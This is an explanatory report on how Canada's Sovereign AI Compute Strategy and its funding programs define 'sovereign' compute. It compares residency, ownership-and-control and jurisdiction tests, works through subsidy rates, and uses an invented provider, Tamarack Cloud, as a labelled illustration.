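# What "sovereign" means in the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy: residency, ownership and jurisdiction

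## The compute strategy and the three tests of sovereignty

The Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy is the federal government's plan to give Canadian companies and researchers more computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). Ottawa launched it in December 2024 with up to $2 billion, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, runs its programs. The government has never adopted a single definition of "sovereign" across these programs. Ministers and officials have applied the word to machines located in Canada, to companies that Canadians own and run, and to infrastructure that operates under Canadian law. A provider can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others, so the choice among them affects where public money goes.

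### Compute and the companies that rent it out

ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* page defines AI compute as "the computational resources required for AI systems to perform tasks". That covers processing power, storage and networking. The expensive part is usually the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. An AI developer needs compute to train a model, by adjusting it repeatedly using large amounts of data, and then to run the model whenever a customer uses it.

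Most young companies rent computing power because buying the hardware takes a lot of money up front and it ages fast. In *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, a critique of the program, MacMillan estimates that today's most advanced GPUs will be obsolete in two to three years. A cloud provider takes on that risk. It runs data centres and sells time on them, so a start-up can rent a hundred GPUs for just a month.

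The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, all American. Each groups its data centres into regions, some of them in Canada, and lets customers choose which region stores and processes their data. A Toronto start-up can keep its data on machines near Montreal while renting them from a company based in Seattle. Much of the dispute over "sovereign" compute is about whether that start-up's cloud spending should count as sovereign.

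Compute is scarce, whether Canadian or foreign. Data centre builders need large purchase commitments before anyone will finance construction. They can choose between an established foreign buyer with strong credit and a Canadian start-up short of cash, the technology news site BetaKit reported in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). Boston Consulting Group puts Canada's AI data centre capacity at 300 megawatts, a measure of the electricity the machines can draw. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released in June 2026 as AI for All, cites an estimate that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030, about 18 times that capacity. ISED expects hyperscalers to supply a large share of what those users need.

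### Where the $2 billion goes

In the Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024), the launch news release of December 5, François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, divided the money from Budget 2024 into three parts:

- Up to $700 million for private data centres. Companies, consortia and partnerships between universities and industry could apply through the AI Compute Challenge for help with building or expanding commercial AI data centres in Canada.
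- Up to $1 billion for public infrastructure. Most of this is for a supercomputer under the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP). The rest is for a smaller secure facility, which Shared Services Canada and the National Research Council will lead, and for quick additions to existing public machines.
- Up to $300 million for the AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of the cloud computing bills of small and medium-sized Canadian AI companies.

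The federal government's bargaining position differs across the parts of the strategy. For the supercomputer, it can write ownership and governance terms into the funding agreement before construction starts. The access fund pays bills from existing suppliers, many of them foreign, and officials have to decide which bills are eligible. ISED calls Canada's sovereign compute capacity "nascent", so a rule that suits a new public supercomputer could leave the small companies that use the fund with few places to rent compute.

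As of December 2026, the access fund stands at $1 billion, including the $700 million that AI for All added. SCIP offers up to about $890 million for building and running the supercomputer, according to ISED's *Program guide*, and ISED still lists up to $700 million for private data centres. Budget 2025 proposed $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, but $800 million of that came from the 2024 budget, as MobileSyrup reported, so budget announcements can't simply be added to these sums. The original $2 billion also does not pay for the large private data centres for which Ottawa was seeking proposals in January 2026, an ISED spokesperson said in BetaKit's *Feds call for proposals to build large-scale data centres in Canada*.

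### A word without a definition

Ottawa consulted on the strategy between June and September 2024, after it had committed the money. ISED summarised the roundtables and more than 1,000 submissions in its *What We Heard Report* (2024). Companies most commonly got their compute from hyperscalers, and small firms stayed with them because they lacked a cost-effective alternative. Many could not easily leave their provider and faced steep price increases as they grew. In the online survey, 45% of Canadian AI firms and developers named high cost as a barrier. Researchers, who use public machines free of charge, complained more about a shortage of compute.

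Participants did worry about foreign dependence. They listed data sovereignty and security among the top benefits of infrastructure that Canadians own and control, and they expected it to reduce foreign governments' influence, make Canadian rules easier to follow and protect intellectual property. Concerns were most pressing in health care and defence. These answers may overstate the worry, because ISED had asked respondents what benefit they saw in "Canadian-owned and controlled" infrastructure, which presumes that there is one. The department also reported that data sovereignty and the location of storage were not the main concerns for most participants; industry mostly wanted cheaper compute.

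In the consultation report, ISED also writes as though location and control guaranteed jurisdiction and ownership. The department says that infrastructure in Canada and under Canadian control keeps sensitive data "under Canadian jurisdiction, under Canadian ownership".

The strategy's own text is no more exact, and neither the launch release nor the strategy's page defines "sovereign". Outside the strategy's name, the word appears only once in the release, to describe the supercomputing infrastructure. On the strategy's page, ISED promised to help safeguard Canadian data and intellectual property and described the future supercomputer as "Canadian-owned and located". On its *AI Compute Challenge* page, ISED said it wanted private data centres that "uphold data sovereignty". MacMillan had to infer the criteria, which were Canadian ownership, Canadian legal jurisdiction, a location in Canada,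 and connections through Canadian networks.

The government defined "sovereign" later, one program at a time, and still has no single federal definition. ISED defined sovereign infrastructure for the supercomputer, but only "in the context of SCIP". In AI for All, the department wrote more generally that infrastructure must operate "under Canadian control and Canadian law", but did not explain "control". On November 26, 2026, the government revised the access fund and set criteria for a sovereign compute provider, the type of supplier that now earns the fund's higher subsidy. In *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026), ISED spokesperson Leela Polushin said that these criteria apply strictly to the fund's new subsidy, although "the principle is consistent" elsewhere.

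Without a fixed definition of "sovereign", politicians can apply the label broadly. BetaKit's opinion article *What Canada's AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, described an Ottawa expansion by Nokia, a Finnish company, as sovereign AI in practice, pointing to Canadian jobs and research. The project would not qualify if sovereignty required Canadian ownership.

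### Residency, ownership and control, jurisdiction

Three tests cover most of what federal programs and their critics have meant by the word.

A service passes the residency test if the customer's data and the machines that store and process it are in Canada, even if a foreign company runs the machines. The access fund's first rule, in 2025, was a residency test.

The ownership and control test covers who owns the provider or the infrastructure and who decides who may use the machines, on what terms, and when to switch them off. A provider passes when Canadians do both. The owner does not always have control, because a contract can give day-to-day decisions to a tenant or another party. SCIP's definition and the access fund's November 2026 rule both rely heavily on this test.

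A provider passes the jurisdiction test when only Canadian courts and authorities can compel it to act or to hand over data. The result depends on the company's legal ties, not on where its servers are. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities can compel a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is in another country.

Tamarack Cloud, an invented provider, has one data centre, in Sudbury, Ontario, and a parent company in Texas. It passes the residency test because every machine and file is in Ontario. It fails the ownership and control test because the parent holds all its shares and sets its budget. It also fails the jurisdiction test because a US court can order the parent to produce any data the parent controls.

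If a Canadian pension fund bought Tamarack and a board in Toronto made every decision, the company's ownership and control would be Canadian. Jurisdiction would still depend on what else the company did. If Tamarack opened an office in Chicago and sold to American customers, a US court might well have authority over it, even though no American owned a share. According to the opinion article in BetaKit, expansion into the United States often brings new legal obligations, and a firm can stay Canadian in character while foreign legal processes govern important parts of its systems.

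Suppose instead that Tamarack stays out of the United States but buys some machines in Iceland and sends customers' work there in busy weeks. Its owners and directors are still Canadian, but it fails the residency test for that work, and Icelandic authorities have some power over whatever is on the machines.

### The harms behind the tests

People want sovereign compute for different reasons, and they often argue past one another because the word hides this. Lawrence Zhang, head of policy at the Centre for Canadian Innovation and Competitiveness, an Ottawa think tank, listed the reasons at a webinar on which Lowey (2026), in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*, reported. Zhang counted five problems under the one word:

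- keeping data safe from intruders
- resilience, so that systems stay up when something fails
- jurisdiction, meaning which country's authorities can demand the data
- whether Canadians own the infrastructure
- industrial policy, which aims to grow Canadian companies and keep more of the value they create at home

All are real, Zhang said, but "they're not the same problem and they don't all have the same fix".

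The jurisdiction test addresses foreign access to data. Residency gives some protection, since foreign police cannot enter a building in Sudbury, and it lets companies in regulated sectors meet rules on where their data must stay. But it does not stop a foreign court from sending an order to the provider's head office. People disagree about how often this would happen. Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, thinks the risks are "in most cases, overstated" and would rely more on encryption, so that a foreign government would get only "a scrambled mess". Encryption protects the data from such an order only if the provider does not hold the key.

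A second fear is that a foreign party cuts off the service. Tabish called this the "kill switch scenario", in which Washington decides that Canada is no longer an ally and orders American companies to stop working with it. AI for All raises the same worry about platforms that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. Residency offers almost no protection here, because a data centre in Ontario doesn't help customers whose American operator has locked them out. The ownership and control test matters most, but jurisdiction also matters, since a government acts through the companies it can command. MacMillan notes that Canadian data centres will still depend on American chips and Taiwanese fabrication, so even a provider that passes both tests could keep its existing machines running but be unable to replace them. Jaxson Khan, who heads the consultancy Aperture AI, told the webinar that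 he worries less about a kill switch than about Canadians being at the back of the queue for the best models and cloud services.

The third harm is public money flowing abroad. ISED complained in AI for All that small companies on foreign cloud platforms are "sending Canadian dollars offshore". McIntyre reported that the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants a narrower definition of "Canadian" in federal funding and procurement for the same reason. Only the ownership and control test addresses this harm, which occurs every time a foreign-owned provider collects a subsidised bill, even without a court order or a shutdown. Preventing it would also most obviously benefit particular firms. Graeme Harrison, whose company Simply Silicon builds AI data centres in Calgary, told the webinar that much of the sovereignty talk comes from firms that lobby for government contracts and subsidies.

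Zhang argued that bundling these problems pushes governments towards building and owning things in Canada, which he called "a pretty weak proxy" for control. The criticism is fair for access to data, since a Canadian owner with business in the United States may still have to answer to a US court. It fails for the third harm, which is about ownership itself. Khan's own standard for sovereignty, "Are we free from coercion?", also leaves out that harm, as does Solomon's similar promise, in BetaKit's account, that "key sensitive data" would be "free from coercion". Both phrases cover foreign access and cut-offs but give no reason to prefer a Canadian supplier to a well-regulated foreign one.

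The three tests largely don't cover two of Zhang's problems. Hackers can break into a badly defended server no matter who owns it. A provider that passes every test can also have an outage. Participants told ISED in 2024 that users of domestic data centres in Western Canada often rely on facilities in Ontario, where an unplanned shutdown could disrupt their projects.

The tests also differ in how much work they require of an official reviewing applications. To check residency, the official needs little more than the data centre's address and a contract that keeps the data there. Checking ownership means examining share registers and board powers, and checking jurisdiction may require a legal opinion.

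## Residency: machines and data in Canada

The access fund's 2025 rules required a cloud provider to have a Canadian corporation and data centres in Canada to count as Canadian, but its owners could be almost anywhere.

### The June 2025 rule

ISED set out the test in section 1.4.5 of the fund's program guide (June 24, 2025 version). A provider had to be "legally registered and incorporated in Canada" and operate data centres on Canadian territory, with all the infrastructure, storage and processing behind its AI services in the country. A foreign company can meet the incorporation requirement by setting up a Canadian subsidiary. In a note under the rule, ISED said that multinationals with Canadian registered entities would count as domestic if they confirmed that the infrastructure and data a customer used "resides and stays in Canada".

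In the same guide, the department required unincorporated Indigenous applicants to be at least 51% owned and controlled by Indigenous people or organizations, but it set no ownership threshold for compute providers. A provider's headquarters mattered only if it was in a country under Canadian sanctions or one that raised national security concerns.

The fund covered up to two-thirds of eligible costs with providers that met the rule, until March 31, 2028. It covered up to half for compute abroad, which ISED planned to stop funding after March 31, 2027. Applicants had to be companies with fewer than 500 employees and projects costing between $100,000 and $5 million. A company that used machines in several countries had to split its bill by location.

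A start-up with $900,000 in eligible costs at Tamarack Cloud, the invented Sudbury provider with a parent in Texas, could claim up to $600,000 from the fund for work done in Sudbury if Tamarack had a Canadian corporation. For the same work in an Ohio data centre, it could claim up to $450,000. If Tamarack instead had Canadian owners but sent a third of the work to Iceland, the start-up could claim up to $400,000 for the Sudbury portion and $150,000 for the Icelandic portion, or $550,000 in total. That is $50,000 less than it could claim if the Texan-owned Tamarack did all the work in Sudbury, because the fund based its share of the costs on where the machines were.

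McIntyre confirms that bills from a hyperscaler's Canadian region and from a Canadian-owned cloud both qualified for a 67% subsidy in the fund's first phase. The subsidy therefore gave a start-up renting Amazon's machines in Virginia a reason to move its work to Amazon's machines in Montreal, but no extra reason to switch to a Canadian-owned cloud. That changed in November 2026, when the government set the top rates at 80% for sovereign compute providers and 50% for Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies.

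### The hyperscalers' place in the market

The 2024 consultation had shown that many of the fund's potential customers already used a hyperscaler. Amazon holds 42% of Canada's public cloud market, Microsoft 31% and Google 12%, according to figures from the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a competition policy group, reported in Global News' *3 U.S. tech firms own 85% of Canada’s cloud market, report says* (2026). Their combined share is 85%, compared with 66% worldwide. These figures cover public cloud services in general, so they are only a rough guide to who rents out GPUs, where specialist firms also compete.

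The group wants less concentration, but it grants that other providers can't match what the three companies offer at scale. Customers get machines at once, pay by the second and can grow from a few users to millions without building anything. Google also recruits customers early through accelerator programs that give Canadian AI start-ups up to $350,000 in cloud credits, according to BetaKit's *Canada hopes to build a sovereign cloud to counter US dominance*. By the time such a company has the revenue or investors to apply for the fund, moving its product to another cloud may take a lot of work. The fund would not cover the data transfer fees, which ISED made ineligible.

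The federal government has also spent almost $1.3 billion on cloud services from American companies since 2021, mostly from Microsoft, Global News reported. Of the eight companies on its list of approved cloud sellers in September 2025, all but ThinkOn were American.

Amazon and Microsoft each have two Canadian cloud regions. Amazon opened one near Montreal in 2016 and one in Calgary in 2023, and it plans to invest up to $24.8 billion in Canadian infrastructure by 2037 (AWS, 2026). Microsoft has data centres in Toronto and Québec City. Microsoft's *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) describes a $19 billion commitment for 2023 to 2027, with stronger "digital sovereignty" among its purposes.

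### "Sovereign" services from American companies

In September 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney said his government would support a "Canadian sovereign cloud". Within days, Google announced a "Sovereign Cloud" for Canadian customers (Osborne, 2025, *What Does a 'Sovereign Cloud' Really Mean?*). It includes a data boundary, a set of controls that let customers keep their data in Canada and limit who can access it. For intelligence and defence customers, Google also sells air-gapped systems, which have no connection to the internet.

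Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised in December 2025 to "keep Canadian data on Canadian soil", according to w.media's *Microsoft commits CAD 19 billion investment into AI infrastructure in Canada*. UC Today's *Microsoft to Spend $7.5B on Canadian AI Expansion* lists processing in Canada for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, among the company's planned additions for 2026. A promise to store files in Canada would not by itself cover processing, because a request to an AI model can be processed abroad even if the files stay in Canada. ISED's 2025 rule covered both storage and processing.

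The other two Microsoft items were Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud software on machines in the customer's building, and an open-source framework for setting up AI systems within Canadian borders. AWS emphasises restricting access. It says its hardware prevents even its own staff from reaching customers' work without consent, and it lets customers hold encryption keys that AWS cannot use.

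None of these services changes who owns the provider, but some offer the customer much more than others. A data boundary is a residency guarantee with access settings. Customer-held keys limit what the provider can read, and with Azure Local the customer also has physical possession of the machines.

Osborne, a researcher at the Canadian Shield Institute, calls the marketing "sovereignty-washing" and argues that no cloud from an American company is compatible with sovereignty, wherever the servers are. Haggart (2026), a political scientist at Brock University, wrote of Microsoft's pledge that few words had "been abused as much". The complaint about the label is fair, because a buyer who sees "sovereign" may assume that the provider answers only to Canada. The products still have some value, since a hospital that holds its own encryption keys is better protected than one that only selects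 the Toronto region.

### Cohere's data centre in Cambridge

The first investment under the compute strategy also went towards machines in Canada that an American company runs. On December 6, 2024, the day after the strategy's launch, Chrystia Freeland, then the finance minister, announced up to $240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments. According to the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute* (2024), the money would help Cohere raise enough private capital to persuade its partners to build a new AI data centre in Canada, which other Canadian firms could also use.

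The Government of Canada (2025) finalised the deal the following March, as the first award under the AI Compute Challenge. Ottawa would pay about a third of a $725 million project. In its news release, the government promised "domestic compute capacity" but did not name the company that would provide it. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*, reported the same day that the provider was CoreWeave, a New Jersey cloud company, and that Cohere would use the federal money to help buy computing power from it.

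ISED has since confirmed the arrangement. Its *Strategic Response Fund* statement on the project describes a facility in Cambridge, Ontario, "built and operated by CoreWeave", with Cohere as anchor tenant, the main customer whose commitment makes the building viable. The statement adds that Cohere does not operate the facilities it uses. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists attracting investment from a data centre provider as one of the contribution's aims, and Cohere may have to repay part of the money.

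CoreWeave doesn't own the building either. BetaKit named three American owners, Ascent, Related Digital and TowerBrook Capital Partners, which had a loan from the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board. The *CoreWeave* listing in Baxtel's industry directory shows that the site is operating and that CoreWeave leases it from Related Digital.

Ottawa had a practical reason to accept this. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst told Hemmadi that the company was not training its models in Canada because it could not get the compute there. It had used American infrastructure from companies such as Google. A senior federal official said the new site would let Cohere move some of that work to Canada, "grounding them in the Canadian market". Canadian data centre operators objected that a program meant to build Canadian capacity was financing an American rival. The official replied that Cohere had chosen the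 operator, and Frosst said it had done so through a competitive process. The official also called the deal a likely one-off, since no other Canadian AI firm was large enough to justify a new data centre on its own. The official expected later awards to go to Canadian compute suppliers.

The Cambridge site passes the residency test but fails the ownership and control test, even though Canadian taxpayers and pension savers helped to finance it and its anchor tenant, Cohere, is Canadian. As the main customer, Cohere presumably has some bargaining power over CoreWeave, but it can enforce only the terms of its contract.

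Ottawa's next deal with Cohere is much larger, and its published terms on compute still concern location. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes an equity investment of up to $1.6 billion. In return, Cohere must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters and commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. The published terms do not require Canadians to own or operate that infrastructure.

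### The case for residency

Supplier choice was one of the access fund's three stated objectives in 2025. ISED wanted recipients to use "a diverse range of external compute suppliers" to keep up with a fast-changing industry. AI companies have different needs, and a subsidy tied to a short list of domestic firms poorly serves a company that needs a particular chip for two months. Market concentration weakens this argument. If recipients' spending in Canada had matched the market shares above, three companies would have received 85 cents of every dollar. The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project proposed that the government buy only services that work with competitors' systems, which would make switching cheaper. It also warned that subsidies for Canada's big telecom companies without such conditions would give them control of the market.

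A shortage of computing capacity limited how selective ISED could be. In March 2024, The Dais, a Toronto think tank, found that Canada had the least publicly available computing power in the G7, with half the performance of the next lowest country, the United Kingdom. Osborne, a critic of the hyperscalers, accepts that Canadian companies can't yet meet the country's demand for cloud services and that the hyperscalers can probably undercut them. The capacity argument weakens as domestic firms build data centres. The telecom company Telus opened an AI data centre in Rimouski, Quebec, in September 2025, and its competitor Bell was planning several in British Columbia.

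Supporters of residency can also point to investment. Foreign companies that build data centres in Canada hire people there and add computing capacity that Canadian customers can use. AWS estimates that its Canadian data centres will contribute about $43 billion to the country's economy. The access fund can explain little of this investment, because its original budget of $300 million was less than 2% of Microsoft's commitment alone. The Cambridge project is better evidence, because a federal contribution helped bring that data centre to Ontario.

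Geist (2026) notes in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* that data a Canadian-owned company stores and processes in Canada is subject to Canadian law and within reach of Canadian courts. Much of this also holds for a foreign company's Canadian region, because an Ontario judge can make an order against a subsidiary in Ontario more easily than against a company with no presence in the country. Solomon told a Montréal conference in 2025 that the most important definition was that "sensitive data is subject to Canadian law". Residency does much to meet that standard. Solomon's wording does not require Canada's jurisdiction to be exclusive, and Geist notes that it is not.

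### Location and control

Even strong critics of the hyperscalers want data kept in Canada. Appleton (2026), in *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, calls residency "a necessary but insufficient condition" for a sovereign cloud. He also wants freedom from foreign legal orders, day-to-day operation by people accountable under Canadian law, encryption keys held by customers or Canadian authorities, and the power for Canadian institutions to audit the provider. A data centre's location guarantees none of these. Two customers in the same Toronto building could have quite different protections, depending on their contracts and on who holds their keys.

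Even when machines and stored data are in Canada, data can leave the country in transit. Appleton cites research showing that a significant share of internet traffic between two points in Canada passes through the United States. A start-up in Halifax could rent machines in Montreal and keep every file there, yet its customers' requests could still cross the border. ISED's definition of a Canadian provider covered infrastructure, storage and processing but did not mention the network route between the customer and the data centre.

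The more serious problem is that a provider could be pressured into shutting off service, known as the kill switch scenario. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute, told BetaKit that a large American company "could be bullied to temporarily turn off cloud for businesses and public services". Bednar said the result would be like the 2022 Rogers outage, "but way worse". That network failure cut off phone and internet service for millions of Canadians. The 2025 guide required a recipient claiming the higher rate to document its provider's incorporation and the location of its data centres, but not who could suspend the service.

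## Ownership and control: who owns the provider and who decides

Between September 2025 and November 2026, the federal government moved from promises about data to rules about who owns and runs the machines. Under these rules, which differ by program, a university can build the public supercomputer on machines it controls by contract, but the access fund now pays its top rate only when the provider is Canadian-owned.

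### From sensitive data to Canadian control

In September 2025, Solomon promised only that "key sensitive data" would be free from coercion. That would presumably cover a hospital's patient records, but probably not the public web pages a start-up uses to train a model, regardless of who owns the machines it rents.

Ottawa then applied the word "sovereign" to whole facilities. In January 2026, it called for proposals for large sovereign data centres. It also made an agreement with Telus, which is Canadian, unlike CoreWeave, the operator of the Cambridge data centre.

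That spring, ISED put control into program rules for the first time, in the guide for SCIP applicants. In June, AI for All extended the idea to sovereign infrastructure in general, which must operate "under Canadian control and Canadian law". This requirement goes well beyond Solomon's promise because it applies regardless of what data the machines hold.

In early November 2026, the government pledged in Budget 2026 to support 500 megawatts of computing capacity, more than the 300 megawatts that Boston Consulting Group counted in all of Canada's AI data centres. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology strategy* (2026) describes the capacity as "domestic", which could include an Amazon data centre in Montreal. Stan (2026) writes in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* that Ottawa will bring 500 megawatts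 "of its own" online, which sounds like public ownership. BetaKit reported that one purpose of the pledge is to help smaller start-ups that larger buyers are crowding out. These start-ups need reserved capacity more than they need a Canadian-owned provider.

The November 26 revision of the access fund was more specific. Polushin, the ISED spokesperson, said the new criteria apply only to the fund's subsidy, so they don't govern the 500 megawatts. McIntyre reported that she described Canadian control over "capabilities and decisions that are critical to our national interests" as the consistent principle elsewhere. The fund's ownership rule is stricter than the one for the national supercomputer, even though a start-up's cloud bill is rarely critical to the national interest.

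### The supercomputer's definition

ISED's SCIP guide defines sovereign infrastructure as a "Canadian-located, Canadian-governed system" that keeps data residency, operational control and decision-making authority in Canada. It then sets out four requirements, which are often worded less strictly than this definition.

The first covers data. The opening sentence uses the word "ensures" for residency, but the detailed requirement is that operators manage data "prioritizing data residency in Canada". An operator could read "prioritizing" as permission to keep a backup abroad.

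The guide also requires Canadian entities to own the core computing and storage equipment or control it by contract. ISED will consider leased equipment if applicants show how the lease would meet the sovereignty requirements. The guide is less strict about ownership than an earlier Government of Canada release, which had described the supercomputer as Canadian-owned and on Canadian soil.

The infrastructure clause also calls for safeguards to make it harder for a foreign party to "unilaterally" block or restrict the machines. This is the closest any of the programs comes to addressing the kill switch directly. The safeguards need only reduce the risk, and the word "unilaterally" could still allow a supplier to suspend service under contract terms the Canadian side had accepted.

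Under the third requirement, Canadian institutions or organizations must decide on system components, who may use the machines and for what purposes. ISED explicitly excludes foreign vendors and governments from those decisions and wants the Canadian side to have enough expertise to exercise its authority. Applicants must explain how their experts could inspect proprietary code under a non-disclosure agreement and review changes to firmware, the software built into the hardware. The expertise clause is the best part of the definition because a university that approves every decision has little control if it cannot tell what a vendor's update does.

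Under the last requirement, hardware and software may be foreign-made, but supply contracts should favour Canadian installation and support "when possible" and limit dependence on a single vendor.

ISED also requires the lead applicant to be a non-profit or a post-secondary institution incorporated in Canada, though companies can join as partners. This makes ownership much easier to check, because a public university has no shareholders who could sell it to a foreign buyer. In its guide, ISED asks for each partner's location and role, who owns the site, and what leases or third-party interests affect it. The guide sets no ownership threshold for the partners.

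Suppose a university in Ontario leads a bid and leases machines from the invented Tamarack Cloud, still owned by its Texan parent. The contract lets the university choose the users, inspect the firmware and veto any suspension of service. The bid could plausibly meet ISED's definition despite Tamarack's American ownership. If the parent shut the machines down anyway, the university could sue, but its researchers would have no supercomputer in the meantime. A university that owned the machines and employed the people running them would be in a much stronger position.

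Ross and Hamdullahpur lead the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which coordinates computing for researchers. In *AI sovereignty depends on scale and consistency*, they argue that public compute must be on Canadian soil and must reduce dependence on foreign-owned commercial clouds. Under such a lease, Tamarack's machines would meet only the first condition.

### Sovereign compute providers since November 2026

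The access fund's new criteria apply to the company that sends the bill. As McIntyre reports them, a sovereign compute provider must:

- be incorporated and registered in Canada
- be Canadian-owned and operated
- have its governance and decision-making authority in Canada
- process and store data in Canada

The first and last items carry over from the 2025 residency rule. The other two are new and exclude the hyperscalers' Canadian subsidiaries from the top rate. Tamarack would fail on ownership even if its contract satisfied SCIP, so it could house a "sovereign" supercomputer without qualifying as a sovereign compute provider.

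McIntyre's account of the criteria gives no percentage for "Canadian-owned" and leaves open whether ownership means shares or votes, which can differ when founders hold a special class of shares. "Operated" is equally vague. A Canadian-owned company could rent capacity in Amazon's Montreal region and resell it to start-ups under its own brand. Its owners, directors and billing staff would all be Canadian, while Amazon ran the machines. If ISED looks only at the seller, the fund would pay 80% of that bill and much of the money would go to Amazon. The 2025 guide required providers to operate physical data centres, and keeping that condition would prevent most of this.

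The conditions for the lower rate are also unclear. McIntyre ties the 50% rate to Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies, but BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund* (2026) gives no condition on location. The difference matters to a start-up using machines in Ohio, which would have lost its support after March 2027 under the 2025 guide.

### A listed company with foreign shareholders

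The missing percentage causes the most trouble for publicly traded companies. Tamarack, for example, could separate from its Texan parent and list in Toronto, with its directors and managers in Sudbury. Canadians might then hold 52% of the votes and foreign investment funds the other 48%, with no fund holding more than 5%.

The Investment Canada Act, which governs foreign takeovers, treats an entity as Canadian-controlled if one Canadian, or a group of Canadians who vote together, owns a majority of the votes. If no person or group has a majority, the entity can still qualify when Canadians together own most of the votes and no foreign investor controls it in fact. Tamarack qualifies on the second ground.

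Now the foreign funds buy another 4% on the exchange. That leaves Canadians with 48%, and under the act, Tamarack is presumed not to be Canadian-controlled unless it can show otherwise. Its directors, staff and machines have not changed. If the access fund counted shares in a similar way, the maximum subsidy on a customer's $1 million bill could fall from $800,000 to $500,000 because of trades that neither the customer nor Tamarack took part in.

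A headquarters test gives a more stable answer. *Budget 2026 says "sovereign" 114 times* (Canadian Shield Institute, 2026) defines a Canadian company as one with its headquarters in Canada and no foreign parent or government in majority control. Tamarack would remain Canadian after the trades because scattered funds are not a parent. The institute applied the definition to Tenstorrent, a chip designer founded in Toronto that is lobbying Ottawa. Tenstorrent does not meet it because it moved its headquarters to Silicon Valley, although it has no foreign majority owner as far as the institute could tell.

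Telus, whose shares trade in Toronto and New York, is a simpler case than a young cloud company. As the Canadian Shield Institute's *Canadian Dupes* (2026) notes, the Telecommunications Act already has strict rules on who may own and control a telecom company. ISED could accept compliance with that act as proof of Canadian ownership and control. A listed company that only rents out GPUs has no equivalent proof, so it would need to know which test ISED applies before promising customers the 80% rate.

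### What the higher rate is worth

At the maximum rates, a $1 million bill now costs the customer two and a half times as much with a foreign company's subsidiary as with a sovereign provider:

| Provider | Maximum rate | Fund pays | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either type, under the 2025 rules | Two-thirds | About $667,000 | About $333,000 |
| Sovereign compute provider, since November 2026 | 80% | $800,000 | $200,000 |
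| Foreign company's Canadian subsidiary, since November 2026 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |

A sovereign provider could therefore charge $2.5 million for work that a hyperscaler does for $1 million, and the customer would pay $500,000 either way. The government would pay $2 million instead of $500,000. Competition among Canadian providers and their need to sell to unsubsidized customers should keep prices well below that ceiling. Still, part of the extra subsidy could end up as higher prices instead of cheaper compute for start-ups.

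The advantage shrinks on large projects because the fund considers eligible costs only up to $5 million, and the customer pays everything above that. With a hyperscaler bill of $4 million, the customer pays $2 million. A sovereign provider could charge $6 million, or 1.5 times the hyperscaler's bill, before the customer would pay more.

Under the 2025 guide, ISED reimbursed companies only after they had paid their bills, and it could make the contribution repayable. If those terms still apply, a start-up choosing the $2.5 million provider would have to pay the $2.5 million itself before being reimbursed. Few companies that need help with a $1 million bill could comfortably pay that much up front.

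The first call under the new rates may also come too early to get many customers to switch providers. *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the call covers health and life sciences and that companies have until December 17, 2026, to submit a statement of interest. Applicants must already have an agreement with a compute provider, BetaKit reported. A company that has built its product on Microsoft's cloud is unlikely to move it in three weeks, so some applicants will probably accept the 50% rate. Later calls should have a larger effect, since the fund has committed about $118 million to 89 companies so far and has more than $880 million left.

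Solomon was open about the commercial purpose, saying in a statement quoted by BetaKit that encouraging companies to use Canadian providers would help create demand for infrastructure "owned, operated, and governed in Canada". The higher rate is an industrial subsidy that reaches providers through their customers. It directly addresses the complaint about public money flowing abroad, and it may eventually reduce the risk of a cut-off by giving customers alternative providers. It does less to limit foreign access to data because, as Geist points out, a Canadian owner can still face a foreign order.

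### The argument over wider use

The Canadian Shield Institute wants Ottawa to use similar criteria when it awards federal contracts. Bednar told McIntyre that the fund's definition was "the clearest definition we've seen". Her institute argues that public money meant to build Canadian companies will fail to do so if foreign companies can collect it by presenting themselves as Canadian. *Canadian Dupes* adds that such criteria would not be unusual, because Ottawa already sets ownership rules for airlines and telecom companies.

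Current procurement rules are much looser. The Buy Canadian policy gives Canadian bidders extra points on large federal contracts. It first covered contracts worth at least $25 million, and Ottawa planned to extend it to those over $5 million in spring 2026. Foreign firms that do business in Canada can qualify for the points, Procurement Minister Joël Lightbound told The Logic. A senior official took a similar position when the government released its defence industrial strategy, saying that sovereign capabilities "are not defined in terms of Canadian companies or by ownership", according to an article in Policy Options (2026). The article, written by the head of a Vancouver automation company who bids for federal contracts, argues that much of what officials score as Canadian content would not pass a serious test. It proposes judging sovereignty by "effective control" of the systems the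 state depends on.

The Western Standard reported that strict ownership rules could complicate procurement and have unintended consequences for Canadian companies that operate abroad. The rules could also provoke trade complaints from Washington. RBC's *Sovereign AI* reports that an American industry association, in a submission on the North American trade agreement, labelled Canada's online news and streaming laws discriminatory. A subsidy that pays 80% for Canadian-owned clouds and 50% for American ones could easily draw the same complaint.

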